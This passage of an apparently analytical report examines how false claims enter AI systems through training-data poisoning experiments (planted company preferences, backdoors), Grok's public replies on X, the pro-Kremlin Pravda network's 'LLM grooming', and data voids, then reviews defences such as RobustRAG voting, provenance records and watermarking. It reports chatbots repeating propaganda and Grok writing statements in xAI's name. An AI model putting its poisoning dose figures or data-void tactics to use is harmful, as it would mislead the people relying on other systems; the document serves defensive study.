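Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would change a model by training models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They added short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault. They used 40 different texts for each pair and repeated them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

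They then measured how often each model rated the favoured company's side as more likely in comparisons it had not seen during training. A model with no preference would score 50%, and clean models scored 51% to 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this score before and after instruction tuning, which is later training that teaches a model to answer requests. The tuning data contained no planted text.

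| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the highest dose shifted every model by about 20 points. Tuning removed much of this shift, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The study does not establish the reason for this difference.

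The remaining shifts in the two largest models were small and may be partly chance, since each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons. The planted text in these tests also looked like a chatbot conversation, with labels for the two speakers. Without the labels, the highest dose had almost no effect on the two largest models after tuning (+0.1 and −0.3 points).

These results are more reassuring than those of Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs lasted in tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tuned their models in two stages, while Graf and colleagues used only one. The studies also differ in their training data, planted claims and tests, so it is hard to say which is the better guide to commercial models. Commercial models are far larger than any model in either study.

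The untuned models fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share. The 65-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. They shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points.

For the largest model, even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the insertion tests, all of which would have to survive extraction and filtering. After tuning, that dose produced a shift of 2.3 points. A single comment about the spoon race would presumably have no measurable effect.

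This weakens one of the study's arguments. Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion estimate with the figure of 250 documents and conclude that an attacker could reach that number by trying to post on 100,000 to a million pages. But the 250 documents planted a backdoor, and they averaged 1,680 tokens each, more than 30 times the length of the comments. The calculation doesn't show that 250 short comments would plant even a backdoor, much less a false belief.

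False beliefs survive better than backdoors when developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed almost all the planted gibberish but left about 65% of the claims that one company was better than another. A rewriting model is meant to preserve the meaning of a sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

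### X posts and shared chats in Common Crawl

A stranger can cause a Grok reply, like a comment, to appear on a site that somebody else owns. But the study's estimate does not apply to X, because crawlers have much less access to X than to an ordinary blog. Google has pointed out that Common Crawl contains little from X, and there appears to be no published count of the X posts in it. X also displays posts with scripts, so a crawler that saves pages before scripts run would probably miss the text, as it misses advertisements.

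X used to let anyone crawl its site if they followed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers may open. In September 2023 it banned crawling and scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent, according to TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023).

Developers can get posts through X's official data service, but X's developer agreement (2025) forbids using them to train "a foundation or frontier model". Taking posts without permission may also carry a financial penalty. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the terms in force since 9 October 2026, puts the penalty at $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day in breach of the rules, outside the EU, the UK and a few other European countries. X's notice of the October changes, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), mentions nothing new on crawling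 or AI training, so the ban presumably still stands.

Since January 2026, X's terms have also made users responsible for their prompts and for what those prompts produce, according to *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). On paper, this means that someone who gets Grok to make a false claim is responsible for the reply.

Despite these rules, other AI companies may have collected posts from X by copying them before the ban, obtaining X's consent or ignoring the terms. People also quote Grok's answers outside X. Newspapers printed parts of its supposed apology in January 2026, and a crawler that could not open the original post could still have copied the articles. Quotation is probably the likelier route into the training data of developers other than xAI. Answers that make the news are more likely to be collected this way, and an article may include context that the reply lacks,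 such as the request that prompted it.

Shared conversation pages are easier to reach, as the number of Grok chats in Google's index showed. But Common Crawl chooses its pages separately, and no one has published a count of the shared chats it holds.

Removing shared chats from search results doesn't necessarily keep them out of training data, because a noindex instruction does not stop a crawler from keeping a copy of the page for another purpose. Blocking crawlers is more effective, at least when they obey. If a chat did get into Common Crawl, it would still have to pass a developer's filters. The 5.5% figure is for pages with comments, and pages that consist entirely of a chatbot conversation could pass at a higher or lower rate.

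### Whether xAI trains on Grok's replies

xAI does not need a crawler to get posts from X. Under the October 2026 terms, users give X a licence to use what they post for training AI models, as ConductAtlas records. On its help page about Grok, X states that it may share public posts with xAI, along with users' "interactions, inputs and results with Grok on X", to train Grok and other models. A result is what Grok produces, so this permission covers its replies. For people who use Grok on its own website or app, xAI likewise reserves the right to train on both their prompts and Grok's responses.

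There is good evidence that xAI uses X posts in general, although permission to use the replies does not prove that it uses them. The Swiss data protection regulator (FDPIC) looked into X after it became known in 2024 that the company was training Grok on users' data. The regulator's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) reports that users can object to this use of their public posts.

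The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists "social media posts" and data from users among the sources. In August, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026) described the same training as including "X social media posts". Both summaries report more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

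Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI reported using all six types of source on the EU's form, including user data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose whether they trained on people's interactions with their AI models. xAI had previously revealed less about its training data, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* had scored the company 0 for disclosing which data from its own products it used in training.

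Some of Grok's public replies have therefore probably been in its training data. xAI may remove them, since training a model on its own answers can reinforce its mistakes. On the EU form, developers state which services the user data came from and what kind of data it was, such as text or images. A developer could answer correctly without revealing whether it had filtered out its own bot's posts.

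X's opt-out doesn't clearly cover public replies either. Users can opt out of xAI training on their posts and on the results of their exchanges with Grok. But a public reply is also a post from Grok's account, and other people may quote it in their own posts. X does not explain how the setting applies to Grok's post or to the posts that quote it. Someone who wanted a false answer to reach the training data would also have no reason to opt out.

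A Grok reply skips most of the formula's first two steps because it is already on X, which can supply it directly to xAI. The reply must still pass xAI's filtering. xAI says it applies quality filters and removes unwanted material such as violent content, but it has not published how much gets through.

The amount of text still matters. Mei and colleagues' figures imply that Grok posted more than four million replies in one week of August 2025, and one about Nether Quell would be a tiny fraction of them. If Grok gave the same false answer to thousands of people, or thousands of people quoted it, the claim would be more likely to affect a model trained on that text. The "MechaHitler" joke spread that widely, but xAI attributed Grok 4's use of the name to a web search, so even that case is not evidence of an effect through training.

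Yiming Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs and check which ones survive. xAI could do this with X posts. An outsider would have to find a false claim that existed only in Grok's old replies, then ask a later model about it with web search switched off.

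## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

In the training experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but it is less clear how much text it would take to change a large model's answers to ordinary questions. A network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda, the Russian word for "truth", publishes millions of articles a year. Since early 2025, many reports have said that the network is influencing chatbots.

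The Pravda network's sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels. No public-facing bot is involved, so the case begins at step 3 of the five-step chain, when crawlers collect the pages. The case helps show how much the sheer volume of material matters.

### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts about 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counts 182 domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites, because several addresses can lead to the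 same site. Many of the sites often carry the same article in machine translation.

Most reports say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but this is an estimate. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each posted in 48 hours in early 2025. It then scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, so the estimate is very rough. It is probably too low, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

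Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and NewsGuard presented the estimate as the network's output in 2024. The order of magnitude still seems right, since DFRLab's *The Pravda network* reports that the lab's researchers and the Finnish company CheckFirst found more than 3.7 million articles.

Hardly anybody reads the Pravda network's sites. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and the network's typical Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and some articles contain obvious translation errors.

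### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the Pravda network's most likely audience was software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for deliberately placing large amounts of material where it will make large language models (LLMs) more likely to reproduce a particular view. People use the term for both training-data poisoning and retrieval poisoning.

The evidence about intent is indirect. The network duplicates its articles on a huge scale, makes little effort to attract readers and uses search engine optimisation. The American Sunlight Project also suggested two other motives, which could both apply. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and sites such as Wikipedia pick up their claims, or they may want readers to see the same claim in several places, because people tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly.

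Sources disagree about when the network began, which weakens the timing as evidence. The American Sunlight Project argues that it began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and a footnote in the American Sunlight Project's own report also gives early 2022.

NewsGuard went further and said it had "confirmed" that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow and produces propaganda there. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives "can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist had thought of influencing AI this way, but not that he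 was speaking for TigerWeb.

A cheap automated network might also continue without readers because its sponsors like large numbers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Nobody has published instructions or internal documents from the network that would settle the matter.

### One answer in three, or one in twenty

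Two studies in the spring of 2025 tested how chatbots handled the Pravda network's claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues, who published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

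| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests on 22 April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each in three styles | 13, including five from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The last two rows show that the studies' findings differ much less on how often chatbots cite the network than on how often they repeat its claims.

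The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested each story with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a prompt from someone trying to produce misinformation. Its published percentages combine all three. In one leading question, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

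Neutral questions did not always produce correct answers. NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots said they had, citing the network. The event was staged. In November 2025, media researcher Alena Radina asked ChatGPT and Copilot about this story and the one about Truth Social, and both chatbots rejected the two stories. Radina called the test anecdotal in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

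The results also depend on how answers were scored. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims as repeated even when the chatbot flagged them as disinformation. That isn't quite fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that labels a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk.

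The data from Alyukov and colleagues give a rough idea of how much scoring could affect the misinformation rate. Of the 30 answers that linked to the network without confirming the claim, ten described conflicting reports and another ten called the claim unverified. If NewsGuard's rules counted all 20 as misinformation, the rate would rise from 5% to about 10%. Some answers without links may have been just as vague, but scoring is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

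The choice of chatbots may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the second study. NewsGuard tested several smaller products as well as the best-known ones, but did not publish separate results for each. NewsGuard's report had also been public for nearly seven weeks by the time of the second study. Companies could have corrected their chatbots' answers to the five questions taken from the report, and chatbots could find new articles explaining why the stories behind those questions were false.

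The 5% figure is less certain than 416 answers would suggest. Alyukov and colleagues repeatedly asked each chatbot the same 13 questions, so the answers cover only 52 combinations of question and chatbot. All 34 links to the network came from five of these combinations. A few different questions could have changed the result considerably, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

Neither figure measures the network's own influence. In NewsGuard's test, 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network. In the other study, 17 of the 21 false answers did not use it as a source. Two of the chatbots NewsGuard tested never cite sources, so the network may have influenced some false answers that don't link to it. But the network copies its stories from elsewhere, and the chatbots may have found them there or agreed with a leading question.

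### Volume and scarcity

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cited the network because of data voids, not successful grooming. They compared three kinds of question:

- Three were about well-known claims that journalists had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers linked to the network.
- Five came from NewsGuard's report. Of 160 answers, 14 linked to it.
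- Five closely followed obscure stories that the researchers had found only in the network's articles. Of 160 answers, 20 linked to it.

The network's millions of articles made no visible difference to chatbots' answers on subjects with plenty of reliable coverage. They appeared in answers when a question was so narrow that few other pages dealt with it. The researchers say an ordinary user would receive a false answer this way only if the question were very specific, the subject poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards ineffective.

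The links show only what the chatbots retrieved from the web, so they do not rule out grooming through training data. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could target data voids deliberately. They doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on obscure subjects.

That argument is not conclusive. Copying everything is an easy way to have a page ready for almost any obscure question, whether or not the operators planned it. In a data void, one page can be enough to produce a false answer, as the invented hot-dog contest showed. The network's volume may matter mostly because it covers so many subjects, with repeated copies of the same story adding little.

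NewsGuard does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study, but its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, had blamed the same gaps a year earlier in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Lawfare likewise treats data voids and deliberate seeding as compatible explanations. The disagreement is mainly about how large the problem is and whether the network is to blame.

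NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (December 2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated Russian false claims in 20% of answers to a new set of 30 prompts. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, said the Pravda network had published about 18,000 articles on each false claim, filling an "information void".

Brill's average is close to the network's estimated yearly output divided by 207, the number of false claims NewsGuard has found on the network's sites. If he calculated it that way, it is far too high, because many of the articles have nothing to do with those claims. The American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles from the site aimed at the United States and found that 20 were about a recent air accident in Washington.

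NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for keeping such material out of their chatbots' answers. This gives it a reason to present the danger as serious, though it doesn't make its results wrong. The results would be easier to check if NewsGuard published all its prompts and how each chatbot responded.

### Tests in 2026

Newer studies still report very different figures. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128. Because the organisation chose such subjects, these rates are weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions on Ukraine. The rates also include contested claims, which may not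 be false.

The British think tank Demos examined a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or reinforced the outlet's claims, and 52% refuted them. Another 31% used the claims without naming their source, which deprives readers of an important reason to doubt them.

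In the most reassuring result, from December, Greene and Shapiro found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. This held for questions about the Kremlin's preferred narratives, and even more for general questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

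Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small tests that relied on people to assess each answer. They built an automated system to ask questions and assess the answers on a larger scale. Their result is compatible with a high failure rate in data voids, since a chatbot can do well on most questions about Ukraine and badly on a few obscure ones. How often people ask the obscure ones is still largely unknown. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help answer this.

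Other groups are using similar tactics. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an advice column from October 2026, describes a supposed American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm had built the site with money from the Israeli government. The column advises journalists and does not measure whether chatbots repeated the material. It also suggests that whatever a chatbot takes in from the web becomes training data, which can happen but is not automatic.

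### Links on Wikipedia and in Community Notes

The network's pages can also reach AI systems through sites that people trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A reader, search engine or model developer might discount a claim on a Pravda site but accept it from Wikipedia.

About four fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Most led to a site about Crimea that belongs to an early part of the network. DFRLab sees signs of a coordinated strategy, but does not show who added the links or how many supported a false statement. An editor may have needed a source for a local election or a soldier's biography and used the first one they found. Many of the pages on Ukrainian Wikipedia were about Russian military losses, which Kremlin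 propaganda would be unlikely to promote.

DFRLab also found 153 Community Notes on X that mentioned the network's sites. Most cited them to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origin, so the notes are poor evidence that propaganda was gaining credibility. Software could still extract the false claim without the correction, as Google's answer box may have done with the claim that eggs can be melted.

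In a simple test, DFRLab and CheckFirst asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's content. None warned users about the sites, even though some of the sources they listed were reports exposing the operation.

### Pravda pages in training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the Common Crawl archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's main English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site provides a sitemap, a list of addresses that helps crawlers find its articles.

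DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but its evidence for the Pravda network shows only that the pages are available for training. The pages would still have to pass developers' filters, and near-identical copies are obvious candidates for removal. They also make up a tiny share of the archive, though they could matter more on obscure subjects or in languages with less text.

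The researchers then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had memorised other propaganda. They gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. It completed a false story by the Russian broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The text was therefore probably in the training data, but the test does not show that a chatbot built on the model would present the story as true when asked about it.

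Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 pages from one of the sites of a second Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. One widely copied article had left a clearer trace in the model than these pages did.

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network produced most of its articles, so this test cannot show whether models have learned from them. Some developers already filter the network's sites out of their training data anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one such model and cites the 3.6 million articles and NewsGuard's one-third figure as part of the reason.

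## Defences at each step

Different companies control different steps of the chain. xAI can change how Grok answers, but not what Perplexity retrieves. The table lists possible defences roughly in the order of these steps. Those marked "Proposal" appear to have no published test against false bot answers.

| Defence | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Show the request with the reply | Bot operators | Proposal |
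| Decline to write statements in the company's name | Bot operators | Proposal |
| Check links before posting them | Bot operators | Proposal |
| Never count the bot's earlier posts as evidence | Bot operators | Proposal; xAI uses a weaker version |
| Correct or delete false replies | Bot operators | Proposal, with some support from incidents |
| Keep shared chats out of indexes by default | Chat hosts | In use, with known failures |
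| Label chats in machine-readable form | Chat hosts | Proposal; EU law requires marking |
| Keep chatbot transcripts from serving as evidence | Search companies | Proposal |
| Combine sources so that a few pages cannot decide the answer | Search companies | Tested in laboratories |
| Count independent origins, not pages | Search companies | Proposal |
| Warn when an answer rests on one weak source | Search companies | Proposal |
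| Record where training text came from | Model developers | Proposal |
| Filter training text | Model developers | Partly tested in simulations |
| Check new models for sudden new claims | Model developers | Proposal |
| Treat bot posts as output and seek a human statement | Newsrooms | Proposal |

### What bot operators can change

X could print the user's request above the answer in Grok's own post, so that a screenshot would normally include both. Reporters who saw Grok's letter of regret in January 2026 would then also have seen the request for a heartfelt apology. The evidence that this would help readers judge the answer is indirect and comes from ETH Zurich researchers, who found it easier to mislead Grok when they also chose the question.

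The main drawback is the effect on privacy, because a user who deletes a request would expect X to delete the copy too. The request also would not reveal a leading post earlier in the thread or an altered picture. Software might extract the answer without the request, just as Bing left out Griffin's warning, so the two should be in the same passage of text.

A bot should also decline to write apologies, admissions or promises on its developer's behalf. Grok could reply that it has no information about xAI's plans and link to the company's official account. This would have prevented both letters and the replies that Reuters quoted. It would also help if xAI stopped posting its own announcements from Grok's account. Users would lose some jokes, and the rule could fail because models don't always follow their instructions. It also wouldn't prevent false claims on other subjects.

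The simplest rule for links is that Grok should never repeat one from a promoted post, since X bans links there. That would have stopped the 2025 advertising scam without anyone having to decide which sites were malicious. Links from ordinary posts need checking against lists of known malicious sites, which are always somewhat out of date. Both measures would block some harmless links, and neither would stop a false claim that contains no link.

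xAI has told Grok not to rely on its past posts, but an instruction depends on the model following it. A more dependable method is to have software remove Grok's posts from the search results before the model reads them. If a user asks what Grok once wrote, the software could let the old post through, marked as a record of Grok's output and not as evidence that the claim is true. This would be cheap, but it probably would not have prevented Grok 4's "surname", because the model found a meme that other people had spread. Software could also look for close copies of old replies, though it would miss paraphrases and many jokes.

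When a reply turns out to be false, the operator should act before others copy it. Google's answer boxes about eating glass disappeared soon after someone complained and the source page was deleted, but the claim about African countries, which a forum user had copied, lasted for months.

Deleting a false reply removes evidence of what the bot said, and a correction that repeats the false sentence gives search software another chance to extract it. A sensible compromise is for the operator to replace the reply, at the same address, with a short notice that Grok answered wrongly and a statement of the correct fact. The operator can keep the original for researchers and courts. But someone has to assess each complaint, and some will be about true replies.

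### Shared chats and labels

Hosts should keep shared chats out of search indexes unless the user separately chooses to publish them. OpenAI took a step toward this in 2025. Hosts must also let crawlers read the "noindex" instruction, which crawlers apparently could not do for Claude's chats.

This default would have kept hundreds of thousands of Grok chats out of Google, and it might have removed one possible source of Bing's error about Claude Shannon. It would not have stopped the Mac malware, which reached its victims through advertisements. It would inconvenience people who want others to find their chats, but a clear option to publish them would mostly solve that.

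Each chat page should also carry a machine-readable label that gives the model's name, the date and the passages the model generated. The label has to mark individual passages because a page can mix sources, as Quora's page about eggs did. The host already knows which text came from the bot, so labelling should be easy. But a label has no effect unless other systems use it. Griffin's page had a machine-readable verdict of "False", but Bing still presented the Shannon paper as real. A label can also mislead if a user makes the chatbot repeat outside text, because the model would then appear to have written it.

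### The EU duty to mark AI-generated text

In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems that only help with editing, without substantially changing what the user wrote, are exempt.

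Organisations can sign a voluntary code and rely on its measures to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. About 190 had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* lists digitally signed metadata and marks that people cannot perceive among the measures. Metadata is information attached to a file or page, and a signature lets software check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several.

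Text is particularly hard to mark. Metadata disappears when somebody copies a paragraph into a comment, but a watermark can survive because it is in the choice of words. The model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule as it generates text, and a detector that has the rule counts them.

Suppose half the words in ordinary text are favoured, and a watermark raises the share to 60%. A 1,000-word article would contain about 600 favoured words instead of 500, which would almost never happen by chance. A Grok reply of 450 characters has only about 80 words, so the watermark would raise the count from about 40 to 48. Roughly one in 20 unmarked posts of that length would reach 48 by chance, so a search engine that relied on this test would wrongly flag many posts by people. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code gives only specialists access to less reliable methods, such as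 detecting watermarks in free-form text.

Article 50(1) separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that an invisible mark is not enough, and that one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually sufficient. Such a notice informs the person who asks Grok a question, but it may not reach someone who later sees the answer quoted elsewhere.

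The guidelines say marking should benefit search engines, among others. But Article 50(2) requires only the providers of generative systems to mark content, so search engines benefit only if the companies that run them look for the marks. Shared technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished when the December deadline arrived, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Poland's enforcement office, the first of its kind in the EU, began work on 28 October. It is too early to know how well companies are complying.

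Even a perfect mark would show only that a machine generated the text. It would not have flagged Germain's hot-dog page, and removing all marked text from search results would also remove accurate answers.

### What search tools should accept as evidence

Companies that run search engines and AI search tools could let users find chatbot transcripts but stop their systems from using them to support claims about the world. A ChatGPT page could still come up for a question about what ChatGPT said, but not for one about eggs. This would have stopped Google's answer boxes about eggs, Kenya and glass.

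The rule should do little harm, since removing all user-generated content barely lowered the graded quality of reports in the Cornell study, and transcripts are a much smaller category. Search companies can easily list Grok's account and the addresses of shared chats. They would find it harder to recognise a transcript pasted into a forum, and the rule does not cover a news article that repeats what the bot said.

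These companies should also count independent origins instead of pages. Suppose a search for the Nether Quell spoon race finds twelve pages. Nine copy the same blog post, two cite that post, and one is a parish newsletter with its own report. The twelve pages have two origins, the blog post and the newsletter. Software could group pages by shared wording, unusual details, links and publication dates, then look for the earliest version in each group. This might have exposed the "Perspective" update, if Lily Ray is right that sites copied it from one another, and it would reduce the weight of the Pravda network's repeated articles.

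Google already uses part of the method when it groups near-identical pages, but an AI rewrite can disguise a copy. Grouping also takes more computing, and it can undercount good evidence if two reporters who investigated separately describe the same event in similar words.

When only one weak source remains, the answer should include that fact. An AI search tool could have told Germain's readers that the contest appeared only on one personal website. Guerra and colleagues found that current tools seldom give such warnings.

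Asking a model to be cautious is unreliable, since it helped in one study and backfired in another. It would be better for separate software to count each claim's origins and add the warning, though some readers will ignore it. The tool should not suppress a claim just because it has one source. The parish council's page may be the only one that gives Nether Quell's market day, and it may be right.

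Google's spam policy treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam. The policy also applies to Google's own properties, including Google Sites. But it is aimed at manipulation, and the Quora bot's false answer about melting eggs was not an attempt to manipulate anyone.

Search companies can also protect particular subjects. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared Google's answers on two subjects during a week in January 2026. One was "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme. Google had demoted problematic pages on this subject after researchers criticised its results in 2015, and in the 2026 comparison its AI Overviews rarely mentioned the theory. The other was the newer claim that "15-minute cities", an idea in urban planning, are a plot to control residents. Of the AI Overviews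 on that subject, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

The researchers conclude that Google can build such protections and should extend them. That is plausible, but two subjects are too few to tell how much of the difference was due to Google's efforts. Protections added after public criticism will also come too late for newly invented claims.

### Combining sources so that a few bad pages cannot win

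Researchers have tested one defence more rigorously. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, published in 2024, introduced RobustRAG, which has a model read each source separately and then combines the results. A simplified version works like this:

1. The system retrieves eight pages about what happens in Nether Quell in May.
2. The model answers from each page without seeing the other seven. Four pages give a sheep fair, two planted pages give a spoon race, and two contain nothing relevant.
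3. The system counts the answers, which makes four votes for the fair and two for the race.
4. It discards anything with fewer than three votes and writes its reply from what remains, so the reader hears about the sheep fair.

A model usually reads all the pages together, so a hidden instruction in one page could make it ignore the others. When the model reads the pages separately, a planted page can affect only its own vote. If no more than two of the eight pages are planted, the spoon race can never reach three votes, whatever those pages contain. Researchers call a system "certifiably robust" when they can prove such a guarantee. The published system counts keywords instead of whole answers, because pages seldom express a fact in identical words.

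On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody had tampered with the sources, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer under any attack within the limit they assumed. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of *PoisonedRAG*'s attacks and indirect prompt injections from more than 90% to about 10%. The models tested were small or old by today's standards, and the method requires a separate model call for every page.

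Voting should help as long as correct texts outnumber planted ones, since the PoisonedRAG attack failed under that condition in tests published in 2025. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups of texts from the search results and combines what the model gets from each group. In its default test, the system retrieves eight texts, one of them planted, and draws groups of three. A random group avoids the planted text 62.5% of the time, but this falls to about 36% with two planted texts and 7% with four.

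*RAGStress* (2026) tested five models with four kinds of damaged source material. All five were almost perfectly accurate with clean sources. False facts and contradictions did far more harm than mistyped numbers or irrelevant text, and moderate contradictions could be more harmful than obvious ones. A filter that catches only obvious contradictions may therefore miss the most harmful ones. The paper leaves it to future work to compare filtering, contradiction detection, provenance tracking, abstention and robust combination under the same conditions, so it is still unclear which works best.

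Voting can fail on the open web. A data void may contain no correct pages, and the marketing firm in the Fudan study delivered 13 posts for $14, which would easily win the vote in the example above. A search tool should therefore group pages by origin and give each origin one vote. If only one origin remains, as with Germain's page, no answer passes the threshold, and the tool can mention the claim with a warning.

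Voting also suits questions with one right answer better than requests for recommendations. If eight pages about brunch in Detroit each praise a different café, none gets three votes. The method would exclude an invented café, but also a good one that only one person has written about.

### Training data

The evidence that a bot's public answer has changed a later model through training is weak, so defences at this stage are mainly precautions. Developers should record the address, date and apparent author of each piece of text they collect, and whether a bot generated it. If xAI kept such records for X posts, it could easily remove all of Grok's replies from a training run. The records would cost money to store and would not identify a bot's words in somebody else's post. Some datasets now let developers check that a file matches the original, which reveals later tampering but does not detect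 a page that was false from the start.

Existing filters usually keep or drop a comment along with the page around it. Developers could instead score each comment separately, or leave out comment sections altogether, though that would also remove genuine discussion. They could also remove near-identical copies more strictly, which should weaken an attack that relies on repetition. Rewriting pages in better prose is a poor defence against false claims, since most of the claims survive.

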